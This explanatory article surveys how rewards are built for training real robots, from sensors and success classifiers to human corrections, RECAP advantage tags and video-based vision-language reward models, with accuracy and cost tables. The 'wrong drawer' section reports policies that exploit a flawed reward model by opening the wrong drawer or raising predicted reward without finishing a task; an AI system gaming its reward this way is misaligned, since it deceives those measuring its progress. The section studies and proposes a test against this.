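The most direct solution is to measure the task with sensors. A position sensor on a drawer gives its opening in millimetres, and a scale under a cup registers how much coffee the robot has poured. These readings can also provide a dense reward, since a drawer open 30 millimetres is further along than one open 10. But a new task usually needs a new sensor, and it is impractical to put one in every shirt a robot might fold.

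Walking needs less extra equipment, because a robot's own motion sensors can estimate its speed and whether it is upright. In 2022, Laura Smith and colleagues used a hand-written reward to train a four-legged robot to walk in the real world in about 20 minutes.

A *success classifier* uses camera images instead of the added sensor. An engineer saves images of the drawer open and closed, labels them, and trains a network to output the probability of success. The robot gets 1 point when this probability passes a threshold. The engineer can collect the images quickly, but may need new ones if someone moves the camera.

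When a classifier supplies the reward, labeling failures as successes does the most damage while most attempts still fail, as with the judge of imagined rollouts. Suppose the classifier recognizes 95 percent of successes but also labels 5 percent of failures as successes, and the robot's policy succeeds 5 percent of the time. In 400 attempts, the classifier rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 19 of the 380 failures, so half the rewards go to failures.

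Checking every frame makes false rewards more likely. If each frame of a failed attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistaken for a success, a 100-frame attempt has a 63 percent chance of earning a false reward. The engineer can require several positive frames in a row, but this won't help if the arm blocks the camera's view for a whole second.

A reward with more than two levels may be easier to learn from than one that marks only success or failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model to predict either success or progress in three simulated tasks. Policies that learned from predicted progress did almost as well as those that learned from the true reward, and clearly better than those that learned from predicted success. A progress score from 1 to 5 worked about as well as a continuous one.

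### Human corrections

A robot that tries to insert a computer chip by trial and error may never succeed, in which case a classifier that rewards success gives it no reward. HIL-SERL, a system that Berkeley researchers introduced in 2024, combined an image classifier with human help. The robot starts with some demonstrations and then practises while a person watches. When it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the person takes over with a hand-held controller, steers it back and lets it continue.

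The algorithm trains on these corrections, the demonstrations, and the robot's own attempts. Because it learns the value of actions instead of only copying them, the robot can become faster than the person who corrects it. The researchers reported nearly perfect success on most tasks, including precise assembly, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. The person has to pay attention throughout, although the robot needs fewer corrections as it improves.

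### From an outcome to a judgement of each action

When a task takes minutes, such as folding a shirt, it is harder to tell which movements contributed to the outcome. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method that the company Physical Intelligence uses to train a vision-language-action model from one success label per attempt.

A person labels the attempt, and the label determines the reward:

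- Every step before the last costs 1 point.
- The last step costs nothing if the attempt succeeded.
- The last step costs a large constant, C, if it failed.

For a successful attempt, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. The failure penalty C, like the penalty for a walking robot's fall, has to be large enough that failing quickly never gives a higher return than succeeding slowly.

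A separate network then learns a value function. Given the camera images and the instruction, it learns to predict the return that actually followed, as in Monte Carlo learning. Frames from before a mistake resemble frames from successful attempts, so the network learns to predict an average of their returns. It predicts a much worse return only once the mistake has happened.

To judge an action, RECAP compares the predictions before and after it, 50 steps apart:

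advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the network predicts that a fold needs another 3,000 steps. If it predicts 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of its usual pace. If a sleeve slips and the prediction rises to 3,400 instead, the advantage is −450.

RECAP turns this number into a text tag, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the policy receives as an input during training. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, and learns which kinds of action go with each tag. When the robot is deployed, its input always contains the positive tag, so it produces the kind of action that had that tag in training.

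The threshold for a positive tag depends on the task. In most cases, about 40 percent of the robot's own data gets the tag. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but was slow, only about 10 percent gets it. Human corrections always get the positive tag, on the assumption that experts correct the robot well.

The tags let the model learn from recordings of failures without a policy-gradient method such as PPO. These methods need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate because the model generates movements by gradually refining random noise. A robot trained with RECAP folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour than one trained with PPO or with a method that gives good actions more weight, although all three methods used the same data.

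### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot. Data from the robot's own practice more than doubled its successful attempts per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved its failure rate. The final policies succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts on every main task except the varied laundry. One policy ran an espresso machine for 13 hours.

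Not every task improved after the first round of practice. Two rounds using only the robot's own attempts made T-shirt folding about 50 percent faster. Box assembly slowed after the first round but reached twice its original rate after the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment. The result shows that the method can remove a specific mistake, but human corrections may have contributed to the improvement.

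RECAP can only tag actions that have been tried, so it also depends on the policy's randomness and on human corrections for new ones. *ExToken* (2026) addresses more structured exploration for vision-language-action models.

### Reward models that watch video

Physical Intelligence still needs people to label attempts. A vision-language reward model can do this labeling instead by estimating, from a video and the instruction, how far the robot got with the task.

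These models need examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. ReWiND, from 2025, creates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so the robot appears to undo its progress. According to *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), the resulting reward lets a policy adapt to a new task without new demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues create artificial failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says to clean the pot, and a partial success if it says to put the pepper on the shelf. They also create failures by cutting successful videos short. Without either kind of artificial failure, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on a five-point scale.

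Other models differ in what they learn to predict. Robometer learns to predict progress and success for each frame, and which of two attempts is better. Robo-Dopamine, according to *ProcVLM* (2026), estimates changes in progress from several camera views, which should help when the gripper hides an object from one camera. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress without special training, using the probabilities that an existing model assigns to its output tokens.

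### How accurate are they?

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each video had a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect) that people had checked. If the five scores were equally common, always guessing 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
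| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 |

(GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it helped write the artificial failures and filtered out examples whose scores it disagreed with. But it also beat GPT-5 on a subset in which people had scored real attempts.)

The averages combine datasets with very different errors. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. Lee and colleagues point to differences in robots, scenes and viewpoints. These tend to change together from one dataset to the next, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar camera angle.

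A person would easily catch some of the mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that never opened the drawer and 2 out of 5 to one that did. It also gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel but didn't put it down. Asked to describe the closed-drawer video, the model wrote that the fingers gripped the handle and the arm dragged the box. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes reward models that give contradictory rewards for the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased.

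Lee and colleagues then used the models to train a real WidowX arm. The arm practised for 6,000 steps on each task, with a reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

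RoboReward was clearly useful, and with 20 trials, the gap between its results and those from human rewards could be due to chance on either task. Policies trained with the more accurate of the two models also performed better. In the researchers' simulated tasks, accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.83, which they take as evidence that a model's accuracy on recorded videos is a good guide to its usefulness in training.

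### The wrong drawer

The reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide if training increases the kind of failure that the model misjudges. Sometimes an engineer can spot this exploitation immediately by checking the success rate. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly policy whose predicted reward rose throughout training, although the policy never completed the task.

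Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case where the success rate also rises. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward, then ran them on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Reward during training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
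|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Failures with the wrong drawer nearly tripled when the reward came from Robometer but hardly changed when it came from the simulator's measurement, a difference of 14 percentage points (95 percent interval about 4 to 25). Robometer appears to have worked if you look only at the middle column. The policies learned to exploit Robometer in simulation, so the experiment shows that this behavior carries over to hardware, not that a policy discovered it there.

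Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success from the starting policy above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 percent, close to chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up just 17 percent of all failures, and Robometer easily recognized the rest.

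Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard formula. If training maximizes reward but penalizes distance from the starting policy, the best new policy makes each possible attempt more or less likely in proportion to

exp(r / β)

where r is the attempt's score and β the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both should increase.

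If every attempt gets the average score for its type (about 0.18 for the other failures) and β is 0.5, a rough calculation shows successes rising from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent. Actual training in simulation raised successes to about 27 percent and wrong-drawer failures to about 25 percent.

This suggests a test that an engineer can run before training. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, a person labels the outcomes, and the engineer checks whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The test correctly predicted the result of all nine of the researchers' comparisons, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. It also works on real video. In the hardware trials, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of the policy's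 attempts.

Fixing the reward is harder without a simulator. In simulation, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, render the images again and score them with Robometer. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of hardware trials, about as often as those trained on the simulator's measurement. But nobody can make this correction for thousands of attempts on a physical cabinet. A success classifier trained on labels for this particular task also avoided the problem in simulation, which supports using this older method when a robot has only one task.

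Ending an attempt as soon as the reward model detects success can make training worse. Robometer's training recipe does this when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. On one set of drawer attempts, the prediction passed that threshold in 73 percent of successes and 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures.

### What learning on hardware costs

The systems report their practice in different units, so the comparison is rough.

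| System and task | Practice on the robot | Human work during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, per task | 1 to 2.5 hours | Constant supervision, corrections |
| Lee and colleagues, per task | At least 86 attempts | No labels when RoboReward gives the reward |
| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts | Labels, resets |
| Amin and colleagues, espresso | 843 attempts, 429 with corrections | Labels, resets, corrections |
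| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 attempts, 720 with corrections | Labels, resets, corrections |

The figure of 86 attempts is 6,000 steps divided by the maximum of 70 steps per attempt. Amin and colleagues report attempts rather than hours, but if every attempt had run to the time limit used in their evaluation, practice would have taken about 33 robot-hours for T-shirts and shorts, 47 for espresso and 320 for boxes, not counting resets. They spread the T-shirt practice over four robots and the box practice over three.

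With 86 attempts, a reward model saves a person only a few minutes of labelling, and someone still has to put the monkey back each time unless the robot can do it. Automatic labels matter more for long training runs. Luo and colleagues' simulated runs used 5,040 attempts each, which would be tedious to label by hand.

Neither the paper by Lee and colleagues nor the one by Amin and colleagues reports how often a robot broke something or had to be stopped, so the safety of their methods can't be compared numerically. Both methods start with a policy that already imitates people reasonably well, which should make wild movements less likely than learning from scratch would. Lee and colleagues also leave that policy unchanged and train only a smaller network, which chooses the otherwise random noise that the policy turns into movements.

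A person who can take over is the most direct protection in any of these systems, because a correction can prevent an accident such as a crushed cup, while a score given at the end of an attempt can only make accidents less likely in later attempts.
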